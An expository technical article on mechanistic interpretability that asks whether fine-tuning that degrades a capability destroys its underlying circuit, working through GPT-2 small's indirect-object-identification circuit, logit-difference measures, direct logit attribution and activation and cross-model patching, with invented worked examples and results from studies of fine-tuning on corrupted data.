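# Whether fine-tuning can degrade a capability while its underlying circuit remains partly intact

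## What does it mean to lose a capability but keep its circuit?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to adapt a language model to a field such as medicine, to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and sometimes to remove knowledge they consider dangerous. It can also make the model fail at something it used to do. The failure alone does not show whether training destroyed the machinery that did the task, or left some or all of it in place and changed something else that keeps its result from appearing in the output. A developer who says that a model has unlearned something needs to know which happened, because machinery that is still there may come back into use.

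Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have mapped the circuits for a few simple tasks in detail. The best-known map describes how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes one kind of sentence. The model is tiny by present standards, but its map is detailed enough to show what "losing a capability" and "keeping the circuit" could each mean.

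### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

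For every token, the model holds a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but keeps whatever one component adds available to later components, unless one of them cancels it.

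Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position up to that point. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of the head's attention that position gets. Two other matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to and what it adds to the stream at the current one. The head's output at position i is W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j, where x_j is the vector at position j and A_ij is the share of attention from i to j. Where a head attends is therefore separate from what it writes, and training can change one without the other.

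MLP layers work on each position separately. They transform what is already there and cannot fetch anything from another token.

The model's final matrix is the unembedding, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. After the final residual stream is rescaled, a token's logit measures how far the stream points along that token's vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the logit is a sum because the stream is a sum, so every head and every MLP layer contributes a positive or negative amount to it.

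All these matrices get their values in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data. Ordinary training scores only the model's output, so it can produce the same change in behaviour through quite different internal changes.

### One sentence, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences generated from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference (the right name's logit minus the repeated name's) averaged 3.56.

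That success rate comes from comparing only two names. How much of a capability a model has, or has lost, depends on how it is measured. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small write its own continuation for 300 such prompts and counted 79.7% correct. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", and these failures made up most of its errors.

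Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour. To find this circuit, they replaced activations with those from sentences with other names, measured how the logit difference changed, and traced the important heads backwards from the output. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the labels below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

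The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads (0.1 and 3.0, and more loosely 0.10) attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Previous token heads and induction heads together provide the same information. The previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) mark the word "went" as the one that follows "John". The induction heads (chiefly 5.5 and 6.9) then attend from the second "John" to "went", because that mark matches the current token.

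Next, four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for the subject, John) act at the final word, "to". About half of their attention goes back to the second "John". They move the information about the repetition to the final word, where it enters the queries of later heads. Their output holds a position signal, roughly "avoid the place where the repeated name first stood", and a token signal, roughly "avoid John". Wang and colleagues inverted or scrambled the two signals separately and found that the logit difference is close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, so position matters more. Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and a scrambled token signal counts as 0.

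Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then produce the answer. They attend from "to" back to the names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. Because of the S-inhibition heads, most of that attention, 0.59 on average, goes to "Mary".

Two other heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model would have such heads. On ordinary web text, head 10.7 suppresses a word that has already appeared and that earlier layers predict will come next, which stops "All's fair in love and" from ending in a second "love". In the IOI task, the suppressed word is the correct answer, but the effect is too weak to change the model's output.

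The last class was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers named eight of these heads backup name movers. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in models trained without it in *The Hydra Effect*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it across several model families, though it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

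"Backup" may also be the wrong word. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the signal of two name movers in graded steps instead of deleting it. Of the circuit's ten heads in the layers above, seven responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the name movers. On this account, the heads oppose the name movers all along, and removing the name movers reduces that opposition. The evidence covers ten heads in one model, and a gentle curve would fit the data as well as a straight line, but the account explains most of the heads without assuming a backup that switches on only after damage.

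A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches the full model's performance. With every other attention head knocked out, the 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference. But the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues found combinations of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than it hurt the whole model, or the reverse. They also left the MLP layers out of the circuit, yet knocking out all of these except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which favours the wrong name, "John". Fine-tuning could therefore make the model's answer worse without changing any of the 26 heads.

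### Four ways to lose "Mary"

Suppose that after some fine-tuning the model no longer completes the sentence with "Mary".

Training may have overwritten the name movers and the heads that could replace them, so that nothing in the model copies the right name to the output any more. Calling this erasure is a strong claim, because it means the model is no closer to having the skill than one that never had it. The claim also covers every part of the network, including parts no one has mapped.

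Fine-tuning may also alter the circuit's heads so that they still act on the output but do something else, such as copying the repeated name. This change can be small, since a negative name mover attends to the same word as a name mover and differs mainly in the sign of what it writes. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, showed that training on corrupted sentences can damage this circuit.

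The circuit's parts may also still work while a competing signal outweighs them. Logits are sums, so the model can answer "John" even when the name movers add their usual amount to "Mary", if another component adds more to "John". GPT-2 small has a mild form of this conflict before any fine-tuning, since the circuit scores about 3.1 with its negative name movers and 4.07 without them. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces language models' mistakes with balanced parentheses to the same kind of conflict, in which faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones.

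Finally, a circuit's parts may still work but not receive their input. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the four S-inhibition heads, the circuit's logit difference dropped to 0.24, close to a tie between the two names, although the name movers themselves were untouched. Inverting both the position and token signals to the name movers had a worse effect. The logit difference fell to −3.16, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied it as readily as they had copied "Mary". A prompt alone can partly cause this failure. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle makes both names occur twice, and the model then ranks the wrong one higher 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found something similar early in pretraining, during a stretch when models do worse than chance on such a task. They already write the repeated name into the output but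 have not yet developed the heads that suppress it.

Real fine-tuning might weaken the S-inhibition heads and strengthen a competitor at the same time. Together, these changes could cause the error even if neither is large enough to cause it alone.

### Three senses of "intact"

A circuit can stay intact in structure (the same components still matter for the task), in function (they still perform the same operations), or in strength (their effect is still as large as before). It can keep one of these and lose another.

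A circuit can include the right attention heads and still not work if it lacks the connections between them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' map but had a faithfulness of 0%.

A model can also keep a capability while the heads that implement it change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the IOI circuit through pretraining and found that individual heads changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six scored between 98.9% and 99.8% on the task, but it took three heads to carry the answer in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. Under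 a stricter threshold, the number in one model went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Some turnover among the heads is thus normal, so a fine-tuned model that uses different heads has not necessarily lost any capability.

Speaking of "the" circuit behind a capability is a simplification. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as the case where two different circuits both reproduce the model's performance on a task. If one known circuit breaks, a different circuit may still describe the same model accurately.

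Strength is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a model can lose some of it and still give the right answer. When Wang and colleagues scrambled only the token signal, the average logit difference fell by almost a third, from 3.55 to 2.45, but the right name still had the higher logit on average. A test that counts right answers could miss most of such a decline. It could also show a collapse when a modest weakening is enough to put the wrong name ahead.

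The most direct way to tell the four cases apart is to put activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, on the same sentence, and see how much of the capability returns. The table shows the pattern that would point to each case, using the name movers as the example.

| Case | Structure | Function | Strength | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Lost | Lost | Lost | Even with the original model's signals as input, no head copies the right name, and relearning is as slow as in a model that never had the skill |
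| Altered | Often kept | Lost | Possibly large | With the original signals as input, the name movers still affect the output but attend to or write the wrong thing |
| Outweighed | Kept, with a rival added or enlarged | Kept | Kept | The name movers add their usual amount to "Mary", and removing the rival brings her back |
| Cut off from input | Kept in the name movers, lost or changed before them | Kept | Low until the input returns | Inserting the original S-inhibition output restores attention to "Mary" and the right answer |

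These tests assume that both models still encode a signal in the same way. If fine-tuning has changed the encoding in both the sending and receiving parts, a transplant can fail even though each model works by itself. A model that has lost its name movers may also still answer "Mary" because other parts compensate, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the original parts survive.

A feature that accompanies a model's failures may not cause them, so researchers need to intervene on it to find out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched 24,576 features of GPT-2 small's internal activity for those that separate failed prompts from successful ones. The strongest was a feature associated with cryptographic keys, which fired on the prompts about "the keys" and almost nowhere else. Removing it lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, which suggests that it was not a competing signal suppressing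 the right name.

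## How does the logit difference show what a circuit still does?

The logit difference is the right token's logit minus that of one chosen wrong token. In the IOI example, it is positive when "Mary" has the higher logit, zero when the names tie, and negative when "John" has the higher logit. It shows changes too small to alter the model's answer, and researchers can divide it among the components that produced it. Both properties help researchers find what is left of the circuit for the right answer when a fine-tuned model gives a wrong one.

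### From logits to odds

The softmax function turns a token's logit z into a probability by computing e^z and dividing by the sum of that quantity over the whole vocabulary. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

p(Mary) / p(John) = e^(z_Mary − z_John)

The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of the right name against the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average of 3.55 means odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, since e^3.55 is about 35. Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A difference of −1.45 means odds of about 4 to 1 for the wrong name.

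These odds compare only two tokens. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so much of the remainder went to words other than the two names. *Copying Before Suppression* reports a more extreme case from early in the training of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and the model's most likely next word was neither name on 98.67% of the prompts. A model can thus measurably favour one of two answers over the other while almost never giving either. The logit difference can therefore help researchers find traces of a capability that no longer shows in the output, but a positive difference does not prove that the model can still do the task.

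### What accuracy and probability miss

Accuracy measures only which name has the higher logit, not by how much. In the fully trained Pythia models, *Copying Before Suppression* replaced the output of one important attention head with its average. In the 1B model, the logit difference fell from 3.23 to 1.63, but the correct name still had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

Accuracy can also give one component too much credit. If several components each raise "Mary" a little relative to "John", the one that happens to push "Mary" past "John" appears solely responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend continuous measures for finding a circuit, though they accept accuracy for confirming one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers a continuous measure in its experiments on the IOI task, using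 the fractional fall in the logit difference over the share of answers that flip.

Probability is continuous, but it responds unevenly to changes in logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also cannot go below zero, which hides components that suppress an answer whose probability is already low. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced all the names in IOI sentences with unrelated ones, which left the originally correct name with a probability of 0.05%. The circuit's two negative name movers then had no detectable effect on probability, but the logit difference still revealed them. The same problem arises with a fine-tuned model that has stopped giving the right answer, because the probability of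 that answer may be too low to show any further suppression.

Subtracting one logit from the other also removes whatever they share. A head that raises the logits of all names equally may matter a great deal for getting the model to write a name at all, but it doesn't help the model choose "Mary" over "John", so it doesn't change the difference.

### Dividing the score among components

The logit difference measures how far the final residual stream points along the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John". *For What Reason?* (2026), which studies how models choose between "able" and "unable", calls this kind of direction the logit difference direction. A component raises the logit difference when it writes along this direction and lowers it when it writes in the opposite direction.

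One step stands between the stream and the unembedding. The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a fixed gain and offset. Only the division gets in the way of a simple sum, because σ depends on everything in the stream at once. If researchers hold σ at its value from the actual run, the score splits up:

logit difference = Σ_i (c_i · d) / σ + constant

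Here c_i is the vector that component i adds at the final word, and d is the logit difference direction, adjusted for the mean subtraction and the gain. This calculation is called direct logit attribution. The sum is exact for a given run, but it does not exactly predict the effect of removing a component, because the removal changes σ. Wang and colleagues left out the scaling when they plotted what individual heads added, after finding that approximating it was complicated and produced much the same plots.

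Attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logit difference. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, so they could score near zero even though the right answer depends on them.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same reading to the whole stream partway through the model. It passes the stream after layer 8, for example, straight to the final normalisation and unembedding, and gives the logit difference the model would have if it stopped there. If the right answer appeared in a fine-tuned model's middle layers and vanished near the end, that would suggest that something late in the network suppresses it. A low reading in an early layer is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that only later layers can convert into an answer.

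### Two models with the same wrong answer

An invented example shows how attribution can separate two kinds of damage. In the original model, the name movers contribute +4.0, the negative name movers −1.0 and everything else +0.55, for a logit difference of 3.55. Fine-tuning then produces two models. In model A, an MLP layer that used to contribute nothing adds a suppressing signal of −5.0, and the rest stays the same. In model B, fine-tuning adds no new signal but changes the name movers' own weights, so that they contribute −1.0.

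- Model A: 4.0 − 1.0 + 0.55 − 5.0 = −1.45
- Model B: −1.0 − 1.0 + 0.55 = −1.45

Both models favour "John" by about 4 to 1, so their answers to this sentence would not distinguish them. Attribution shows that only model A keeps its circuit. Its name movers still contribute +4.0, alongside the new −5.0, whereas in model B the name movers' own contribution has changed sign.

Attribution describes one run, however, and researchers usually want to check it by changing something, most simply through ablation. Without the new signal, model A's logit difference returns to 3.55. Without its name movers, it falls to −5.45, so they were still helping. Removing the name movers from model B raises its logit difference to −0.45, so they had become harmful, but "John" stays ahead because nothing else supplies "Mary".

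### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective than ablation, which removes everything a component carries, because it replaces the component's activation with one from another run. Zhang and Nanda describe the usual procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations, then run it on the second and record the output. They then run the second prompt again with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

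The opposite swap puts an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run to see whether it breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this swap noising and the repairing one denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. If a result needs both of two components, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one in a broken run does not repair it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the result, but breaking one leaves it intact. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

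Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed just the second "John" in the IOI sentences, patching single heads detected one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

An ordinary patch also affects everything after it, so a head may change the output directly or through later heads. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) isolates the direct effect by replacing a component's old output with its new one just before the final normalisation, where the change can't affect any later layer. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

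Path patching changes only the signal that one component sends to another. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit. They first replaced the signal from each head to the output, letting it pass through MLP layers but not through other heads, which identified the name movers. They then replaced the signals from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, which identified the S-inhibition heads. In a fine-tuned model, the same method could show that two heads still work but the connection between them has failed.

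### Patching between two models

Cross-model patching copies activations from one version of a model into another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to explain why fine-tuning had improved a model's performance. Llama-7B correctly answered 66% of questions about which object was in which box, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% correctly. The researchers copied the outputs of small groups of attention heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of one group, which retrieves the object's name, was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' score.

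The encoding in the arithmetic models apparently stayed close enough to the original model's for the transplant to work, but it may not after heavier training.

Patching in both directions is informative when a capability has been lost. Patching activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one tests which activations are enough to restore the answer, and patching in the reverse direction tests which are enough to break it. The table gives the logit differences these patches would produce in the invented example, assuming that no other component reacts and that σ stays fixed.

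| Intervention | Model A (new signal) | Model B (changed name movers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| Original name mover outputs into the fine-tuned model | −1.45 | 3.55 |
| Fine-tuned name mover outputs into the original model | 3.55 | −1.45 |
| Original output of the MLP layer into the fine-tuned model | 3.55 | −1.45 |
| Fine-tuned output of the MLP layer into the original model | −1.45 | 3.55 |

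A third hypothetical model has half of each change, with name movers at +1.5 and a new signal of −2.5. It also ends at −1.45. Restoring either the name movers or the MLP layer raises the score to 1.05 and puts "Mary" ahead again. Placing either change alone in the original model lowers the score to 1.05, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The logit differences show that each change accounts for half of the drop. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that each change fully explains the failure when it is reversed but does nothing when it is added alone.

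Copying the name movers' outputs doesn't show whether faulty weights or faulty input changed those outputs. Inserting the original S-inhibition output, the test for name movers cut off from their input, can distinguish the two. In model B, the name movers would stay near −1.0 even with that output inserted, because their weights are faulty.

Another way to separate the effect of a head's weights from the effect of its input is to transplant the weights. *Copying Before Suppression* identified the attention head that does most to lower the repeated name's logit in a fully trained Pythia model, then copied its parameters into the same head of an early checkpoint that favoured the wrong name. The early model computed the head's activations from its own input. In Pythia 160M, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849. The transplanted parameters could have helped only if the early model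 already supplied the head with usable input, whereas an inserted activation could have raised the logit difference without it.

Researchers can also transfer only part of a head's computation between models. Chhabra and colleagues sometimes transferred a head's attention pattern, leaving the receiving model to determine what the head writes, and sometimes transferred the complete output. In one of their models trained on corrupted sentences, head 8.11 had come to copy the repeated name. Transferring its attention pattern to the original model lowered that model's score on the IOI task, but transferring its output raised the score. Chhabra and colleagues explain this by saying that where a head attends is separate from what it writes, and they conclude that the head's overall effect is negative. But the output already combines both, so the higher score is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.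 A claim about a head's condition should at least specify which part the researchers transferred.

### Recovery and faithfulness

To compare patches, researchers usually express the result as the share of the loss that a patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − damaged) / (original − damaged)

All three terms are logit differences. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the original score. Zhang and Nanda use the same formula within one model, with the clean and corrupted prompts in place of the original and damaged models. The fully trained Pythia 160M scored 3.790, and the parameter transplant recovered (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or about 35%. The transplants in the 410M and 1B models recovered 68% and 41%.

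Recovery values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and they are unstable when fine-tuning did little damage. If the score dropped only from 3.55 to 3.35, an incidental change of 0.1 would count as a recovery of 50%.

Researchers report faithfulness as a gap or as a ratio. For the IOI circuit, the gap is 0.46, and the 87% is the ratio 3.10 / 3.56. A higher faithfulness score does not always mean a better account of the model. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers had a gap of only 0.1. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference can offset leaving out heads that raise it. As a useful second check, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and compared the results. The largest mismatch was 3.09, nearly the undamaged model's entire logit difference.

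After fine-tuning, the faithfulness ratio becomes a misleading measure of whether the old circuit still works. Model A has a logit difference of 3.55 without its new signal and −1.45 with it, so the old circuit's faithfulness is −245%, even though every part of that circuit works as before. In model B, the old circuit gives the wrong answer, but its faithfulness is 100% because it reproduces the complete model exactly.

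The same effect appears in milder form in Prakash and colleagues' results, which use accuracy instead of the logit difference. The circuit they found in Llama-7B reproduced all of that model's accuracy. In one of the arithmetic models, the same heads reproduced only 88% of the full model's accuracy. The circuit's own accuracy had risen from 66% to 72%, but the full model's had risen more. To find out whether fine-tuning harmed a circuit, researchers need the circuit's score before and after fine-tuning, as well as its share of each model's total.

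### Comparisons between logits that mislead

Researchers choose which wrong token to compare against, and a poor choice can hide the failure. If fine-tuning teaches the model to answer with a name from outside the sentence, "Mary" may still have a much higher logit than "John" while "Stephanie" has a higher logit than both. A patch can also raise the difference without raising the logit for "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a damaged run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that merely scrambles the model makes all tokens more equally likely, which lowers the wrong answer and can be mistaken for a repair.

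The easiest remedy is to look at both logits separately. *Copying Before Suppression* adds a stricter score, which subtracts the higher logit of two wrong names, one of them from outside the prompt, from the right name's logit. When the study replaced the outputs of heads that promote the repeated name, the ordinary logit difference clearly improved in all four models tested, but the stricter score clearly improved in only two. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* used multiple-choice questions and compared the right option's logit with the average over all four options. Researchers who don't know in advance what a fine-tuned model will answer can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the complete output distributions, although it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

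Fine-tuning can change the scale of all logits. If it halves them, a logit difference of 3.55 becomes about 1.78 and the odds drop from 35 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but the tokens keep the same order. Chhabra and colleagues found that the logit difference in GPT-2 small rose to 26.83 after 100 passes over correct IOI sentences. The model already ranked the two names correctly almost every time before this training, so the seven- to eightfold increase does not mean it became that much better at the task.

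Attribution has a similar problem. A large new signal increases σ, the number the final normalisation divides by, and so shrinks every other component's contribution. In model A, the name movers' contribution might seem to have dropped from +4.0 to +3.0 even though they write exactly the same vector as before. Comparing the vectors themselves, or dividing by the same σ for both models, avoids this error.

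The scale of the logits affects even the recovery formula, because a patched run uses the receiving model's final layers. Suppose that fine-tuning halved all the logits as well as damaging the circuit, and that a patch repairs the damage completely. The score returns to only 1.78, half its original value, so the formula gives a recovery of about 65% from a starting point of −1.45. Ranks do not depend on scale, so they are a useful second measure. *Copying Before Suppression* used them to confirm that early Pythia models favoured the wrong name, which was the repeated one. In the 160M model, the repeated name had a median rank of 7 in the vocabulary and the right name had a median rank of 13.

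### Patches and ablations that mislead

Backup heads can make a damaged component look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from McGrath and colleagues' work on self-repair that later components make up for about 70% of what a removed one contributed. On that figure, removing name movers that contribute +4.0 would lower the score by only 1.2. Chhabra and colleagues use a formula from Rushing and Nanda to make the hidden part visible:

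change in logit difference ≈ −direct effect + self-repair

In this case −1.2 = −4.0 + 2.8, so self-repair amounts to 2.8. Comparing a component's direct contribution with the effect of removing it shows how much the rest of the network compensates. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences, self-repair around head 9.9 grew. Ablating this head could therefore do less harm after fine-tuning even if the head contributes more. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the backups too, or by patching only the direct path to the output.

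If other heads counteract the name movers in proportion to the name movers' strength, as Ahmad and colleagues' experiments suggest, then restoring the name movers in a fine-tuned model will also increase this counteracting effect. Recovery will then fall short of 100% even if fine-tuning damaged only the name movers.

A patch may also supply the answer itself. In model B, patching in the original name movers' output restored the score to 3.55. That output already points towards "Mary", so it would raise the "Mary" logit in any model that could still use it, even one whose own IOI circuit had disappeared. This is especially likely with patches late in the network, because they include the results of everything the donor model computed earlier.

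This limits what Prakash and colleagues' most striking result can prove, because the heads that brought Llama-7B up to the fine-tuned models' level are the ones that carry the object's name. Another group of heads, which passes on the object's position, provided a better test. Its output also raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, and Llama-7B's own later heads had to turn the position into a word.

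Prakash and colleagues also told the two kinds of heads apart by patching from a prompt about the third of three boxes, which held a computer, into a prompt whose third box held a cross. If the patched heads carry the object itself, the model should answer "computer", and if they carry a position, it should answer "cross", a word the donor prompt did not contain. The same method works between models. If the donor's answer differs from the one the receiving model should compute on its own, the output shows which model's computation produced it.

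A control can also use a replacement activation that carries no donor answer. In the early Pythia 160M checkpoint, *Copying Before Suppression* replaced the activation at the second mention of the name with one from another sentence, and the logit difference rose by 0.953. A random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920, so almost all of the gain came from disrupting the old activation rather than from the content of the new one. For individual heads, the study used averages over many pairs of names in both orders, so that the replacement favoured no particular name.

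Some patches put the model into a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting an IOI sentence: replacing a name with another name, and adding random noise to the name's embedding. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' signal recovered the full logit difference after the name swap, but only about half of it after the noise. The noise had removed the information about which name was repeated, but it had also disrupted the name movers' attention. These heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Under noise they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the other, and restoring the signal did not correct this. Noise also made head 0.10, which helps with the task, look harmful.

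Cross-model patching always mixes the states of two models, because it inserts an activation from one into the other's residual stream. A patch can therefore fail only because the models' encodings no longer match. To test for this, researchers can try the same patch on a task that fine-tuning didn't harm. If performance collapses there too, the encodings have drifted apart, and the original failure isn't evidence that the capability is gone. Researchers can also check whether later heads resume their usual attention after the patch, as Zhang and Nanda did.

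A successful patch can also mislead, particularly when researchers patch only selected directions within an activation. A direction may change the output when patched even if the model does not normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns of this illusion and compares patches of single directions with patches of complete components.

Finally, a faithfulness score such as the 87% depends not only on the circuit but also on what researchers substitute for the activations of components outside it. Wang and colleagues first tried zeros and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average level of an activation. They settled on averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep what the sentences share, such as their grammar, but remove the information that a name occurs twice. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept that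 information, because they all repeat a name, and the components outside the circuit would then have supplied part of the solution.

In a fine-tuned model, the choice of ablation can affect whether a circuit seems intact. Suppose training has made one component push towards refusing by the same amount on every prompt. Replacing the component's output with its average leaves the push in place, so the circuit underneath still seems broken. Replacing it with zero, or with the component's output in the original model, removes the push. The suppressing signal in model A, by contrast, has to oppose a different name in each sentence, so it would largely disappear in an average over many names. Researchers who compare models before and after fine-tuning should use the same kind of ablation for both, state where the averages come from, and check whether their conclusion holds under other methods.

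## What happened to a known circuit when GPT-2 was trained on corrupted data?

Researchers know the IOI circuit well enough to damage it and then examine each part. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with deliberate errors. For comparison, they also trained the model on correct sentences. They later retrained the damaged models on correct sentences to see whether the circuit would return.

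Each dataset contained 6,360 sentences built from 15 templates and 100 names. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of ten sentences, so one epoch (one pass over the data) consisted of 636 small updates to the model's weights.

### Training on correct sentences

GPT-2 small already did this task well, but one epoch of fine-tuning on correct sentences still raised its logit difference from 3.55 to 6.32, and further training raised it more. Chhabra and colleagues searched for the circuit again in each fine-tuned model, then tested the original heads in the same model. The difference between the new circuit's score and the original heads' score shows how much the newly found heads add.

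| Epochs | Whole model | New circuit alone | Added by new heads | Circuit size, as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 1.92% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 1.95% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 1.98% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 2.25% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 2.68% |

By Chhabra and colleagues' figures, the new heads supply about a fifth of the circuit's score in the first three epochs and less than 2% from epoch 25 on, while the original heads supply the rest. The researchers nonetheless describe the new heads as one of the main sources of the improvement. The figures may understate what the new heads could do, because they measure only what these heads add while the original ones are working. If the new heads duplicate the original ones, they might take over much of the task after the original ones are damaged.

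The original heads became stronger in two ways. Name mover 9.9 attended less to the repeated name and wrote the right name more strongly. Head 10.10, one of the backup name movers, began behaving like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 in three epochs. The model's total score more than tripled over the same period, so the head's share grew only from about 11% to 16%.

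The negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit, also grew stronger, even though training that rewards the right name might be expected to weaken them. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that these heads matter to the task indirectly, perhaps through self-repair. A simpler possibility is that stronger name movers could make these heads suppress the name more without any change in their own weights, because they suppress words that earlier layers already predict.

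When Chhabra and colleagues copied only the attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original, the original model's heads did better at the task. At least part of the gain therefore came from where the heads attend, so a change in the scale of all logits can't explain the whole gain.

Fine-tuning on other text had much weaker effects. The logit difference, originally 3.55, rose to 5.39 in a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions and to 4.5 in one trained on mathematical papers, but fell to 3.46 in one trained on Wikipedia articles. Chhabra and colleagues present these models as evidence that the strengthening generalises, although the Wikipedia model does not show it.

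### Does fine-tuning usually strengthen what is already there?

Prakash and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about how models track which object is in which box. Their circuit in Llama-7B has 72 attention heads, which find the position of the right object and use it to fetch the object's name. In Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on user conversations, the same 72 heads reproduced 97% of the model's accuracy. In the versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, they searched again and found circuits of 175 heads. These contained most of the original circuit, and the added heads did the same things as the original ones.

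Both earlier studies used tasks that the models could already do fairly well, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic problems that their models mostly got wrong. Pythia 1.4B, for example, solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and full fine-tuning raised this to 79.2%. The researchers automatically estimated the importance of every connection in the model, kept the top 5% as the circuit, and repeated this at successive points in training. Connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of components. This held across several fine-tuning methods and in two larger models. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing components into a new circuit, instead of just adding components to the old one.

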